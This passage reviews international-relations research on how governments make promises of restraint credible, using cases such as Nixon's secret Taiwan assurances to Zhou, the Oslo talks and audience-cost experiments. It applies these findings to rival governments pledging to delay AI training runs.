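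To see how much the rival learns, suppose α is 1, senders' costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a sender loses 0.1 by leaving things as they are, and containing the sender costs the rival 0.2.

| Transparency (t) | Senders with a hostile policy | Chance that it stays hidden | Chance that a friendly-looking sender is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 50% | 21% |
| 0.2 | 30% | 40% | 15% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 20% | 5% |

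Transparency helps because fewer governments try to deceive the rival, and the rival catches more of those that do. At a transparency of 0.6, a government that appears friendly has only a 5% chance of being secretly hostile.

The result holds only if containment is a moderate burden for the rival. If the burden exceeds the worst harm the sender could do, the rival will accommodate even open hostility, so hostile governments don't need to hide their intentions. If the burden is close to zero, the rival will contain everyone, and looking friendly achieves nothing. Greater transparency can help a hostile government at first, because a rival that used to contain everyone may start to accommodate governments that look friendly, including some that are lying. Beyond a certain point, more transparency hurts hostile governments.

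In this model, the signal is the absence of visible hostility, so a government that stayed quiet would look just as friendly as one whose envoy gave an assurance. A specific promise could still help by giving the rival something to check. For example, a breach of "We will not start a large training run before June" is easier to detect than a breach of a general commitment to responsible development.

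Yoder and Spaniel illustrate the argument with Germany's attempts at reassurance in July 1914. Bethmann Hollweg only had to pretend for a few days that he supported a peace conference. A government that was secretly racing would have to hide a training run for months, which would give its rival far more chances to notice. But if the rival takes months to find out, it may be too late to respond.

### Cover stories

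A rival can also become suspicious without any leak. If a government that promised to pause suddenly has a much better AI model, its rival will wonder where the model came from. In *Cover Stories*, Joseph and Malis (2026) study such inferences and how governments avoid them.

Joseph and Malis open with American policy toward Cuba. In 1960, while the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was secretly organizing exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro, President Eisenhower publicly ended Cuba's sugar quota, and he broke off diplomatic relations a month later. The CIA had privately judged that the Soviet Union would cushion the economic pressure. Outsiders didn't know this, and one exile leader predicted in January 1961 that economic paralysis would help bring Castro down within months. Had Castro fallen, the public measures would have offered an innocent explanation, and Joseph and Malis call such measures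 cover stories.

In their model, a leader can pursue a goal through public action, covert action or both. An audience sees the public action and the outcome, but has only some chance of seeing the covert action directly. If that chance is high and no evidence has appeared, the audience gives the leader the benefit of the doubt. If the chance is low, an unexplained success looks so suspicious that the audience punishes the leader as though it had proof. The leader can then reduce suspicion by also acting publicly, even in a way the leader knows is ineffective.

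The effect can be large in the AI case, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that a government is secretly training a new model. It expects a sudden jump in ability 80% of the time if there is a secret run and 10% of the time if there isn't. If it sees a jump, its suspicion should rise to 77%. Now suppose the government has also been running a public program to get more out of its existing models, and the rival thinks this had a 50% chance of producing the jump by itself. Its suspicion should then rise only to 44%, whether or not the program worked.

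This weakens the case for trusting a friendly appearance. Yoder and Spaniel's liar has to accept a worse policy to keep it secret, whereas a government with a good cover story can keep an effective secret policy and explain away its results. However, public measures can attract attention before the secret policy has succeeded. Soon after Eisenhower's break with Cuba, *The New York Times* reported speculation that the CIA was training an invasion force. A cover story also fails if governments that take the public action usually take the covert one too, because observers can then treat the public action as a clue.

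Joseph and Malis's main evidence comes from the CIA's overthrow of the Guatemalan president, Jacobo Árbenz, in 1954. They find that American officials worried about what others would infer, took ineffective public steps for that reason, and then pointed to those steps when they denied responsibility. Observers at the time found the story convincing. Joseph and Malis also discuss shorter cases, including Australia's negotiations with East Timor over oil. These governments were hiding methods that an audience would have condemned. A rival checking a promise of restraint may be harder to fool, since it has intelligence services and a strong reason to suspect the worst. Even so, both models imply that when a government's inner workings are hard to observe, a lack of evidence against it does little to show that it is behaving as it claims.

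### Power and the assurance dilemma

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that power makes a state's threats more credible and its promises of restraint less so. A strong state can more easily carry out a threat, but it can also more easily make another demand after the other side gives in. Cebul and colleagues expected a record of restraint to offset some of this loss of credibility.

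To test the argument, the researchers surveyed 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Respondents imagined advising the government during a crisis in 2025, when China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China's leader said he looked forward to peaceful relations but threatened "active measures" if the United States refused. The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier deal with Vietnam over the Paracel Islands or pressed Vietnam for more.

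Respondents then judged how likely China was to challenge American forces if the United States refused, and how likely it was to do so even if the United States gave in. They also chose a response, from accepting the demand to rejecting it at any cost. The average answers, before adjusting for respondents' backgrounds, were as follows:

| | U.S. stronger | China stronger | China pressed Vietnam | China kept the deal |
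|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in China's assurance (0–4) | 1.99 | 1.81 | 1.72 | 2.06 |
| Belief in China's threat (0–4) | 1.78 | 2.18 | 1.99 | 1.98 |
| Willingness to resist (four-point scale) | 1.82 | 1.64 | 1.89 | 1.60 |

Chinese superiority made the assurance less believable, as predicted, but it raised belief in the threat by about twice as much, so overall respondents were less willing to resist a stronger China. A record of restraint had a larger effect on belief in the assurance than power did, and it did not weaken the threat. In a simulation that held other characteristics at their averages, a record of restraint made respondents about 13% less willing to resist.

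The effects are real but small. Differences in power account for less than 1% of the variation in how much respondents trusted the assurance, and China's record accounts for about 2%. The respondents were ordinary citizens, but Cebul and colleagues expect officials to react in the same direction, though perhaps not to the same degree. The result about reputation is more encouraging for a government with a large lead in AI, because a single kept agreement increased trust. But that agreement was five years old, and a government making its first promise about AI would have no such record.

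China's assurance in the experiment came with a threat, and combining the two creates a further difficulty. Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, develops Schelling's point that a threat works only if complying will spare the target. Steps that make a threat more frightening, such as massing troops or adding sanctions, can also convince the target that it will be punished whatever it does. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma.

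In *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (2017), Kydd and McManus find in a formal model that threats are useful in many situations, while assurances are necessary only if war would break out without them. Pauly thinks governments neglect assurances even when they need them. In *Deterrence, Reassurance and the North Korean Nuclear Standoff* (2025), he describes deterrence and reassurance as complementary, although most people see reassurance as a way of comforting the enemy.

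*The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion to Pauly's book *The Art of Coercion*, traces the dilemma to several causes. One is that governments sometimes attach the same punishment to several demands. South African leaders refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s because they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue anyway. A rival asked to slow its AI program in return for access to chips would similarly worry that the restrictions would continue if the other government also had complaints about trade and human rights. Pauly recommends tying each demand to its own punishment, as the Obama administration did when it separated Iran's nuclear program from its missiles and foreign policy before the 2015 nuclear agreement.

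A concession can also reveal something that the other side didn't know and might punish. Recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings show that Iraq tried in the 1990s to admit only what it thought its opponents already knew about its weapons. It stopped making concessions once Saddam concluded that nothing would get the sanctions lifted. In 2003, by contrast, Britain and the United States spent many months privately showing Muammar Qaddafi's government what they had already learned about Libya's nuclear program, so that it could give the program up without exposing much that was new. A public declaration could hardly have done this without embarrassing Libya and revealing intelligence sources.

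Pauly's evidence comes mostly from powerful states pressing much weaker ones to give up nuclear weapons programs, and he acknowledges that the dilemma was probably acute in these cases. It might be milder between two AI powers of similar strength. They would still face his remaining cause, that a government may not control everyone who can break its promise. In 1940 a German commander threatened to bomb Rotterdam unless it surrendered. He ordered a halt during negotiations, but the order reached the air base late, and the bombers destroyed much of the city after it had given in. A government that promises to pause AI training has a similar problem if a company under its jurisdiction can start a training run without its permission.

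## How can a shared secret make a private promise believable?

*Costly Concealment* argues that the risk of a leak discourages governments from hiding a hostile policy behind friendly words. In a 2013 article, Yarhi-Milo considers the reverse case, in which a leader says friendly things to an enemy and wants to hide them from people at home. Such words are easy to say, but she argues that the enemy has reason to believe them because saying them gives it a secret it could use against the leader.

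A leader may want to reassure an enemy when powerful people at home would fight any concession, so the leader makes the promise in secret. The enemy could then reveal the promise to those opponents, who could punish the leader, perhaps by winning the next election. A leader who didn't mean the promise would have little reason to take that risk, so in theory the enemy can treat the promise as evidence of good intentions.

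A shared secret is a confidential dealing that either party could harm the other by revealing. An envoy who privately promises a six-month delay in AI training creates a shared secret only if somebody at home, such as a legislature determined to win the AI race, would punish the government for the promise.

Yarhi-Milo calls the part of this danger that the leader cannot control "autonomous risk." The enemy can choose to reveal the secret, and an interpreter, a clerk or a third government might leak it even when both sides want to keep it.

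The danger of exposure can deter liars in particular because they are more likely to be exposed, even though exposure would hurt an honest leader just as much. In an invented example, any leader loses 20 if the promise is exposed. An honest leader gains 8 from better relations and a liar gains 12 by lulling the enemy, and both keep these gains even if exposed. The promise has a 10% chance of leaking by accident. If it doesn't leak, the enemy has a 60% chance of noticing that a liar has broken it, and then reveals the promise in revenge. The risk of exposure is therefore 10% for the honest leader and 64% for the liar. The first row of the table shows what the promise is worth to each on average, and the other rows change one or two of the assumptions.

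| Situation | Honest leader | Liar |
|---|---|---|
| Strong opposition at home; enemy reveals a broken promise | 6 | −0.8 |
| Weak opposition, so exposure costs only 2 | 7.8 | 10.7 |
| Strong opposition; enemy never reveals anything | 6 | 10 |
| Same, but the chance of an accidental leak is 50% | −2 | 2 |

The promise distinguishes the honest leader from the liar only in the first row, because there the enemy can punish a leader who breaks the promise and spare one who keeps it. Accidental leaks affect both alike. They would screen out liars if liars had less to gain than honest leaders, but in the last row liars have more to gain, so only liars make the promise. The theory therefore requires a leader with a lot to lose at home and an enemy that would reveal the secret if the leader cheated.

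### Nixon in Beijing

When President Richard Nixon visited China in February 1972, the United States still recognized Chiang Kai-shek's government on Taiwan and had troops on the island. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation between Richard Nixon and Zhou Enlai* (1972), Nixon privately endorsed five principles on 22 February. There was one China, and Taiwan was part of it. The United States would not support Taiwanese independence. It would discourage Japan from moving into Taiwan as the Americans left. It would support any peaceful settlement and would not back an attack on the mainland from Taiwan. Finally, it would seek normal relations with the People's Republic.

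Nixon also told Zhou, the Chinese premier, that two-thirds of the American forces on Taiwan would leave as the war in Southeast Asia wound down. The rest would leave as China and Taiwan made progress toward a peaceful settlement. Two days later, according to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1972), Nixon said he planned to withdraw the remaining third over about four years, starting no earlier than January 1973. He added that if anyone asked whether he had made a deal to withdraw all the troops, he would say no.

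The Shanghai Communiqué, the public statement that ended the visit, was more guarded. In the passage that the think tank Defense Priorities quotes, the United States noted that Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait believed in one China and said it did not challenge that position. The communiqué named a complete withdrawal as the ultimate objective but gave no date. So the secret was mainly the timetable, the unqualified endorsement of one China and the promise not to support independence.

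Nixon explained to Zhou at length why this had to stay private. The American right opposed any concession on Taiwan. Parts of the left wanted the trip to fail for the sake of the Soviet Union, and Americans sympathetic to India wanted it to fail for their own reasons. In an election year, these groups could together accuse him of having "sold Taiwan down the river". He would then have to make a strongly pro-Taiwan statement, which would make his promise harder to keep. Nixon conceded that Zhou might find this explanation self-serving.

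Yarhi-Milo's theory requires the enemy to understand the leader's troubles at home, and Zhou did not have to rely on Nixon to learn about them. When Nixon complained about leaks, Zhou laughed and pointed out that the records of three American meetings were already public. The columnist Jack Anderson had published them a few weeks earlier.

The Chinese could have exposed the promise at any time, and so could many Americans if they had known about it. Nixon told Zhou that only the people at the table and one other aide, Alexander Haig, would see the full transcript. Even the secretary of state, William Rogers, would get an edited version. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, Nixon's national security adviser, Kissinger, had refused to use State Department translators on his trip to Beijing the previous October for fear of leaks,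 and relied on Chinese interpreters instead.

These precautions did not remove the autonomous risk. On the morning of 24 February, Zhou read a news agency report from Tokyo that the Japanese foreign minister had disclosed wording on Taiwan much like that in a State Department draft. Neither Nixon nor Zhou had wanted such wording in the newspapers.

Zhou seems to have concluded that Nixon meant his promise but might not be able to keep it. He hoped Nixon would stay in office, because there was little use in discussing something today if "someone else takes office tomorrow." He did not ask for a deadline. By the next day he had agreed to wording on Taiwan that would help Nixon calm his critics, and Kissinger thanked him for it, according to a State Department summary of the *Memorandum of Conversation, Beijing, February 25, 1972* (1972). If Zhou had thought the private promise was a trick,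 he would probably have held out for a stronger public statement.

But Zhou had other reasons to trust Nixon. He mentioned that the American Seventh Fleet had stopped patrolling the Taiwan Strait, which he took as an early sign of goodwill. Nixon said he wasn't asking for trust, because leaving Taiwan was in America's interest. Both governments also feared the Soviet Union. The case fits Yarhi-Milo's theory, but Zhou might have believed the same promise from a president with no enemies at home.

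Nixon also gave the Chinese less of a hold over him than he could have. He refused to "make a secret deal and shake hands" on finishing the job in his second term, since that would leave him at the mercy of the press. He wanted nothing in writing, and he asked for wording that left him "running room." Reiter (2025) argues in *Untied Hands* that governments making threats prefer to keep their options open, and Nixon apparently felt the same way about making a promise.

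In February 1972, Nixon offered the Chinese a secret briefing on the Soviet forces facing them. *Assessing Credibility* (Framel, 2023) quotes him telling the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Moscow that May that he would take no steps against Soviet interests "privately or publicly," and that Brezhnev should rely on what he heard in the private channel. Private channels let a leader reassure two rivals who are hostile to each other, and neither can easily check what the other has heard.

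### The road to Oslo

Israel had long refused to deal with the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), which it regarded as a terrorist group committed to its destruction. *Making Peace with the PLO* (Makovsky, 1995) recounts how Israel's leaders abandoned that policy in 1993. Until that January, Israeli law had banned citizens from meeting PLO officials. Two Israeli academics then began talks with the PLO in Norway, and Yitzhak Rabin's government sent officials to join them in the spring.

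Joel Singer negotiated for Israel as a volunteer while still working as a lawyer at a Washington firm. In *Sealing the Deal* (The American Interest, 2018), he describes four months of constant flights between Jerusalem, Oslo and Washington. Israel and the PLO signed the resulting Declaration of Principles on 13 September 1993. Israel agreed to withdraw from the Gaza Strip and the Jericho area and to let Palestinians govern themselves for an interim period of up to five years. The declaration left Jerusalem, settlements, refugees and borders for later talks. In accompanying letters, Israel recognized the PLO as the representative of the Palestinian people, and the PLO recognized Israel's right to exist in peace.

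The PLO or the Norwegian hosts could have revealed the talks at any point. Rabin let few Israelis know about them. According to an associate's account published by the Jerusalem think tank JCFA, he told neither the intelligence agencies nor the heads of the defense establishment. Many Israelis would have been furious to learn that their government was talking to the PLO, and the opposition would have used it against Rabin. An Israeli who opposed the accords assassinated him in November 1995.

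On Yarhi-Milo's account, PLO leaders had reason to think that Rabin would not run such a risk for talks he meant to abandon. The arrival of officials should have strengthened this inference, because Israel could disown two academics much more easily than the director general of its foreign ministry, who came in May. The PLO later signed an agreement that put off all the questions it cared about most, which is consistent with some trust. But it was also short of money and allies after supporting Iraq in the Gulf War, and it may have accepted a doubtful promise because it had no better option.

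The PLO also had secrets to protect. Khalil, in *Oslo's Roots*, finds that its leaders had sought a relationship with Washington since the 1970s while using revolutionary language to satisfy their supporters. Exposing Rabin would have exposed the PLO too. Each side could therefore take the other's presence in Norway as a sign that it was serious, but each also had a reason to stay silent if the other cheated.

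The Oslo talks are a test of a private promise only for the few months when the commitments were secret. By the time Arafat shook Rabin's hand in Washington, the commitments were public, and Rabin could no longer have abandoned them quietly.

### What covert wars can tell a rival

Carson and Yarhi-Milo's 2017 article on covert action makes a related argument about resolve instead of restraint. In their cases, a government secretly sends weapons to a foreign war, and its rival learns how hard that government is willing to fight. They cite Nixon's bombing of Cambodia as one example of a leader using secret force to send a message.

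Covert action is rarely secret from everyone. Local fighters who receive weapons know who sent them, and the rival usually has intelligence services and allies nearby. Carson and Yarhi-Milo compare covert action to a theater's backstage, where governments can see one another's activity but the public cannot. They think governments share enough basic understanding of covert activity to interpret what they see. For instance, sending a new kind of weapon or a larger supply can show that a sponsor is more determined than before.

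A rival has three reasons to take such an operation seriously. The sponsor cannot get back the money and weapons it has spent. It also risks escalation, because the rival may send more weapons or troops of its own. And if the operation is unpopular at home, the leader risks a scandal. Going ahead anyway shows foreign governments that the leader is more willing to take risks than domestic opponents are.

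Carson and Yarhi-Milo used declassified documents to trace these effects in two conflicts. In Angola, the Soviet Union and the United States armed rival movements fighting to rule the country after independence from Portugal in 1975. In Afghanistan, the United States armed the resistance to the Soviet forces that invaded in 1979. They found that in both conflicts, local partners and the opposing superpower observed the secret aid and drew conclusions about the sponsor's resolve.

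The domestic risk here resembles the one in Yarhi-Milo's earlier article, where Nixon was hiding a concession from people who wanted a tougher policy. A leader who secretly arms rebels, however, is often hiding a tough policy from people who want a milder one. The other two sources of credibility hardly apply to a private promise of restraint, because such a promise uses up no weapons and is unlikely to provoke retaliation.

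O'Rourke applies her objection about weakness to each of the three reasons. A covert operation is cheaper than an open one, and the government does not have to account publicly for what it spends. Governments often choose secrecy to avoid escalation. And a leader who hides an unpopular operation may plan to drop it if the public finds out. She quotes Richard Helms, a former head of the CIA, who said such operations were designed so that they "did not explode in the President's face."

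The Angolan case offers some support for this objection. After the American press reported on the secret program in December 1975, the Senate voted to cut off its funds. A Soviet observer who had taken the domestic risk as proof of American resolve would have seen that risk end the operation within weeks.

Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue that the observer has to compare a covert operation with what else the leader could have done. If opposition at home or the danger of a wider war rules out open intervention, the realistic alternatives are diplomacy or doing nothing, and a covert operation makes the leader look more determined than either would.

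O'Rourke accepts this for some cases. The United States could not openly attack the Soviet Union or its East European allies without risking a world war, so nobody would have expected it to. But she counted 66 covert American attempts at regime change during the Cold War and only six open ones, and in most of the covert cases an open invasion was possible. In Guatemala in 1954, American officials thought an invasion was more likely to succeed, but the stakes were too low for them to want one. Their choice of secrecy there fairly reflected how little they were willing to do. She also asks how a rival can tell that a secret operation is meant as a message, since governments have many other reasons for secrecy.

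Whether a private promise is believable depends partly on whether the leader could have made it publicly. If Nixon could have announced a withdrawal timetable without much harm to his policy, his insistence on secrecy would have given Zhou reason to doubt him. But Nixon believed that an announcement would wreck the policy, so Zhou had reason to compare the private promise with silence rather than with a public promise. This reasoning works only if the recipient is sure that the obstacle to going public is real, and a leader who wants to avoid a public commitment has reason to invent such an obstacle.

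Carson's later book *Secret Wars* deals more directly with restraint. A government that intervenes covertly shows that it cares about the outcome, but it also shows that it wants to keep the war limited by avoiding an open challenge. Lawfare's review quotes his phrase for this combination, "moderate resolve and moderate restraint." The message depends on the rival seeing that the government could have done more and chose not to, which is harder to see when a government only says it will hold back.

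### How much would exposure hurt?

Yarhi-Milo limits her theory to leaders who cannot make their assurances publicly because of opposition at home. Framel considers this a serious restriction, since few private assurances meet the condition. He also doubts that governments generally understand each other's domestic politics well enough to judge what a leader is risking.

A promise that is popular at home gives the rival no damaging secret to keep. If most citizens want their government to hold back and no organized group objects, the rival gains nothing by revealing the promise, and the leader might even welcome the publicity. The private promise is then cheap talk again, and the rival may reasonably ask why the leader doesn't make it openly. Leaders who face no organized opposition, as in some autocracies, are in a similar position even if their promises are unpopular.

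It can be hard to tell which situation a leader is in. Nixon told Zhou that some of his advisers thought he could win the election in a landslide by promising to bring American forces home from around the world, so the general public may not have much minded a withdrawal from Taiwan. He feared a smaller number of committed opponents with links to rival candidates. The historian Nancy Bernkopf Tucker likewise writes that Nixon knew he had to appear concerned about Taiwan to placate domestic constituencies, although the record suggests that he and Kissinger rarely thought about the island.

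Research on how Americans react to secrecy gives a rough idea of the size of the penalty. In *Why So Secretive?*, Myrick notes that Carson and Yarhi-Milo's argument, like many others, assumes that democratic publics punish secret conduct, and she tests that assumption. In November 2018 she ran three online experiments, each with about 1,000 American adults. Respondents read about a dictator or a spreading civil war, and about an American plan to help rebels or otherwise intervene. Some read that the government had informed the public, and others that it had kept the operation completely secret. They rated the government's actions on a seven-point scale, and again after learning whether the operation had succeeded.

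The table gives the average change in approval, in points on that scale.

| Experiment | Secrecy, before the outcome is known | Secrecy, after the outcome is known | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Military force, or money and weapons | −0.60 | −0.16 | +1.20 |
| 2. Some respondents told that over 80% of the public opposed interference | −0.57 | −0.29 | +1.21 |
| 3. Secrecy brought no military advantage | −0.89 | −0.55 | +1.19 |

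Americans disliked secrecy, especially when it served no military purpose, but they cared much more about whether the operation worked. The second experiment is the closest to Yarhi-Milo's theory because its government acts against the wishes of most citizens. Respondents who heard about the opposition approved less, by 0.31 points before they learned the outcome and 0.18 afterward. Myrick expected secrecy to lower approval more when the public was opposed, but found no evidence that it did. In one of her models, estimated approval falls from 4.42 for an open operation with no mention of opposition to 3.54 for a secret one that most people oppose. This drop is noticeable but smaller than the gain from success.

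These numbers suggest that the average voter is a weak enforcer of secret promises. They are weaker evidence about organized opponents, who can block a treaty or withdraw from a coalition whatever the average voter thinks. Myrick's respondents were also judging military operations against unpopular targets. They might be angrier if they learned that their president had privately promised a rival to abandon a friend.

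Because success matters, a rival's leverage over a leader may also weaken with time. Exposure does the most damage when the leader has conceded something but gained nothing yet. If the PLO had revealed the Norwegian talks in the spring of 1993, Rabin would have had to defend secret meetings with an enemy without an agreement to justify them. By September he had an agreement signed at the White House, and the Israeli parliament backed him by 61 votes to 50.

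### Would the rival really tell?

A rival that exposes a leader usually loses something too. It may bring down the one person in the other government who wanted better relations, and it shows everyone else that it cannot keep a confidence. Nixon told Zhou that he had never seen a government more careful with confidences than China's, and Zhou promised that China would leak nothing. That kind of reputation helps a government in later talks, and it would lose that reputation if it leaked a secret to hurt a rival.

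The rival's leaders may have opponents of their own. According to New Lines Magazine's *The Diplomatic Subterfuge That Led to the Dangerous Standoff Over Taiwan Today*, Zhou feared that hardliners in his party would attack him just for talking to the Americans. In the autumn of 1971, Kissinger proposed separating what the United States could say from what its policy was, and Zhou agreed.

Carson's research on covert wars shows that even bitter enemies often keep each other's secrets. The introduction to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* notes that the United States and the Soviet Union sometimes colluded to hide an intervention because exposure might have led to a larger war. In an interview with E-International Relations, Carson acknowledged that a government may be more willing to intervene if it is confident its rival will stay silent. Promises have the same problem in the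 third row of the invented example, where the enemy never reveals anything and liars promise freely.

This doesn't defeat Yarhi-Milo's argument, because most of these reasons for silence apply while the two sides are cooperating. If Nixon had kept all US troops on Taiwan and resumed patrols in the strait, China would have had no friendly president to protect and much less to lose by publishing what he had said. China would also have noticed the broken promise, since troops on an island are easy to count. A rival that can't tell whether the other side has broken its promise, as might happen with a hidden AI training run, doesn't know when to retaliate by publishing the promise.

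How much the Chinese could have hurt Nixon by revealing what he had said depended partly on whether they could prove it. Nixon planned to deny any deal, and in 1972 many voters would have believed him over a communist government, at least at first. But the denial could have made matters worse for him if the records later proved it false.

China kept the secret, and the difference between what Nixon said privately and publicly remained after both he and Zhou had died. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *What is the Secret Agreement between the United States and China*, this difference created a misunderstanding about American policy on Taiwan that still damages relations. Officials and allies who have never heard of a private promise are unlikely to act on it.

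Zhou was right to worry about who would take office next. The promise gave China leverage over Nixon personally, because he had made it and would have had to explain it. After he resigned in August 1974, revealing the promise could no longer end his presidency, and it would have done much less harm to his successor, Gerald Ford.

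## What does a public declaration put at stake?

In March 1861, in his first inaugural address, Abraham Lincoln declared that "there will be no invasion" of the Southern states. He repeated the promise in April, after the attack on Fort Sumter. By the end of June he was holding war councils to approve an offensive against Southern forces in Virginia, and on 21 July the Union army lost the Battle of Manassas. Because Lincoln's promise was public, his risk lay in breaking it, whereas Nixon, who privately promised the Chinese that he would leave Taiwan, risked having his promise revealed.

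Fearon built the standard model of this risk in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). In a public crisis between two leaders, each can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows the longer the confrontation lasts. Because a leader who expects to back down does better to do so early, a leader who keeps escalating looks more willing to fight. Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience, such as a democracy, is always less likely to back down.

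The audience cost is only part of what a leader loses by backing down. As Snyder and Borghard (2011) explain in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Fearon separates it from the loss of whatever is in dispute. A president who abandons an ally may lose support even without having promised to defend it. The audience cost is the additional support the president loses because of the promise.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) compares two kinds of costly signal. A government can sink costs by spending money up front, for example on mobilizing troops. It can also tie its hands by creating audience costs, which it suffers only if it doesn't follow through. Leaders in the model never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this raises the risk of war.

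Both articles are about threats, where the audience punishes a leader for failing to act, but with a promise of restraint the audience would have to punish a leader for acting. Suppose that in month five of a six-month delay, a government could gain 8 by starting its AI training run early. If it had shown good faith at the outset by spending 10 to leave a data center idle, that money would be gone whatever it did now, so it would start the run. If it had instead made a public promise, and would lose support worth 10 by breaking it, it would wait. A government that kept the promise would not lose that support.

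Tying hands can therefore solve the problem of month five, but only if the audience notices the breach. Everyone can see when a president who threatened to send troops hasn't sent them, but a training run can stay hidden. If citizens had only a 50% chance of finding out, the government would face an average penalty of 5 for breaking its promise, and would still break it. The chance of discovery would have to exceed 80% to stop it.

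Fearon's warning about war also has a parallel here, because a government that has tied its hands may keep its promise after the reasons for it have gone. If the rival moved quickly ahead in month three, the government would have to choose between falling behind and breaking its promise, which would damage it politically even if most of its citizens now thought the decision sensible.

### Promising to stay out, then going in

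In *Backing Out or Backing In*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues tested whether citizens punish a leader for doing what he promised not to do. They recruited 2,226 Americans online between June and August 2014. The respondents read that one country had invaded another. Some then read that the U.S. president had said the United States would stay out, and others that he had threatened to send forces if the attack continued. The attack continued, and the president either sent forces or did not. In some versions where he changed course, he said that he had received new information and that military experts agreed with the change.

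The table gives the share of respondents who approved of how the president had handled the situation.

| What the president said | What the president did | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| Would stay out | Sent forces | 41% |
| Would stay out | Sent forces, citing new information | 51% |
| Would send forces | Sent forces | 53% |
| Would send forces | Stayed out | 29% |
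| Would send forces | Stayed out, citing new information | 65% |

To isolate the penalty for inconsistency, Levy and colleagues compared presidents who took the same final action. Among those who sent forces, approval was 12 points lower for presidents who had promised to stay out than for those who had threatened to intervene (95% confidence interval: 4 to 19). Among those who stayed out, an empty threat lowered approval by 22 points (16 to 30). Americans therefore punished broken promises of restraint about half as heavily as empty threats.

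A rival wondering whether the president will keep a promise to stay out needs to compare the approval he can expect if he keeps it, 51%, with the 41% he can expect if he breaks it. If he can point to new information, he can expect 51% either way. A government that had promised to delay an AI model could easily claim to have learned that its rival was racing, and its citizens and the rival might be unable to check the claim.

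Levy and colleagues also asked why respondents disapproved. Breaking the promise made respondents only about 8 points more likely to call the president incompetent, but over 30 points more likely to say that other countries would doubt American promises in future. The latter effect was about as large as that of an empty threat. Many respondents apparently saw the damage to their country's credibility without holding it against the president, though other governments might be less forgiving.

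The punishment may have been milder because respondents heard "we will stay out" as "we will stay out for now." Respondents were also somewhat more likely to assume that a president who went in after all had learned something new. Both suggest that a promise's wording matters. A broken promise to delay a training run, for example, would be harder to explain away if it had included the words "whatever our competitors do."

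The experiment does not include a president who sent forces after saying nothing. That would be the natural comparison for a government deciding whether to make a promise or stay silent, and the penalty measured against it might be larger or smaller than 12 points.

The result may not be stable either. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs* (2022) describes a replication from July and August 2021 that again found a penalty for empty threats. However, citizens were no less supportive of a president who broke a promise to stay out than of one who had been consistent. One experiment found a modest penalty for breaking the promise and the other found none, so a rival would be unwise to rely on ordinary American voters to enforce a promise of restraint.

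### Doubts about audience costs

Critics doubt that audience costs matter much even for threats. Snyder and Borghard found hardly any in crises since 1945. Leaders rarely made threats clear enough to commit themselves to acting, and the public cared more about the substance of a policy than about whether the leader had been consistent. Reiter's introduction to his book, *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (2025), attributes leaders' caution to a fear of being dragged into the wrong war. The historian Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen great-power crises and, according to the encyclopedia article *Audience cost*, found no evidence of audience costs in them. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019) argues that audiences judge a leader's competence by how the crisis turns out, which fits Myrick's finding that success mattered more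 to Americans than secrecy did.

A leader can word a promise so that he can later deny breaking it. In a letter in late April 1861, Lincoln denied any purpose to invade Virginia "as I understand the word invasion." A government could similarly promise not to train a "more capable" model and then call its next one a minor update. Snyder and Borghard list several such ways to escape a threat, including claiming that the threat didn't cover what the opponent did.

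They also found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. The few audience costs they found arose where the public had wanted a hard line before the leader spoke. If promises work the same way, a public pledge to slow down would bind a government mainly when its citizens already wanted it to slow down. Citizens who wanted to win the race would probably forgive a broken pledge, especially if their country won.

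Leaders also cannot be sure how the public will respond when they address it. In *Going Private*, Baum (2004) points out that trying to create audience costs can backfire and leave a leader less credible than before. Using data on American behavior in international crises from 1946 to 1994, he found that presidents were less likely to speak publicly about potential adversaries when American interests were modest, unless they were confident of winning a fight.

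Audience costs can reassure a rival only if the rival knows about them. In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) asked 1,404 Americans about a foreign leader who might threaten a U.S. military base. Respondents who read that the leader had made a threat and then done nothing were 28.6 percentage points less likely to think his own people approved of him than those who read that he had made no threat. Respondents expected a dictator to lose about as much approval as an elected leader.

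People can recognize a foreign leader's audience costs when a survey asks about them, but governments may not think about them in a real crisis. Takei and colleagues cite Trachtenberg's work as evidence that Khrushchev did not seriously consider American domestic politics during the Cuban missile crisis, although Kennedy had announced his blockade on television. In another experiment with U.S. citizens, reported in Takei's *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats*, public and private threats both made a country seem more likely to stand firm, and public threats had only a slightly larger effect.

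Even a clear commitment can weaken over time. The experiments in *Untying Hands*, a study of how audience costs change during a crisis, show that a rival can reduce the penalty a government faces for backing down. When the government has made a threat, the rival has every reason to do this because it wants the government to back down. When the government has promised restraint, the rival wants it to keep its word and would rather the penalty stayed high. But the rival might still reduce the penalty by accident, for example by releasing a powerful new AI model during the government's pause, which would give the government an excuse to resume training.

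### When publicity makes it harder to agree

The audience-cost models discussed so far concern the audience of the government making the statement. In *Efficient Secrecy*, Kurizaki also models the audience of the government being threatened. A leader who gives way to a public threat looks weak at home, but may be able to hide giving way to a private one. Kurizaki finds that a private threat of limited credibility can be just as compelling as a fully credible public one. He illustrates the argument with the Alaska Boundary Dispute between the United States and Britain over the border between Alaska and Canada.

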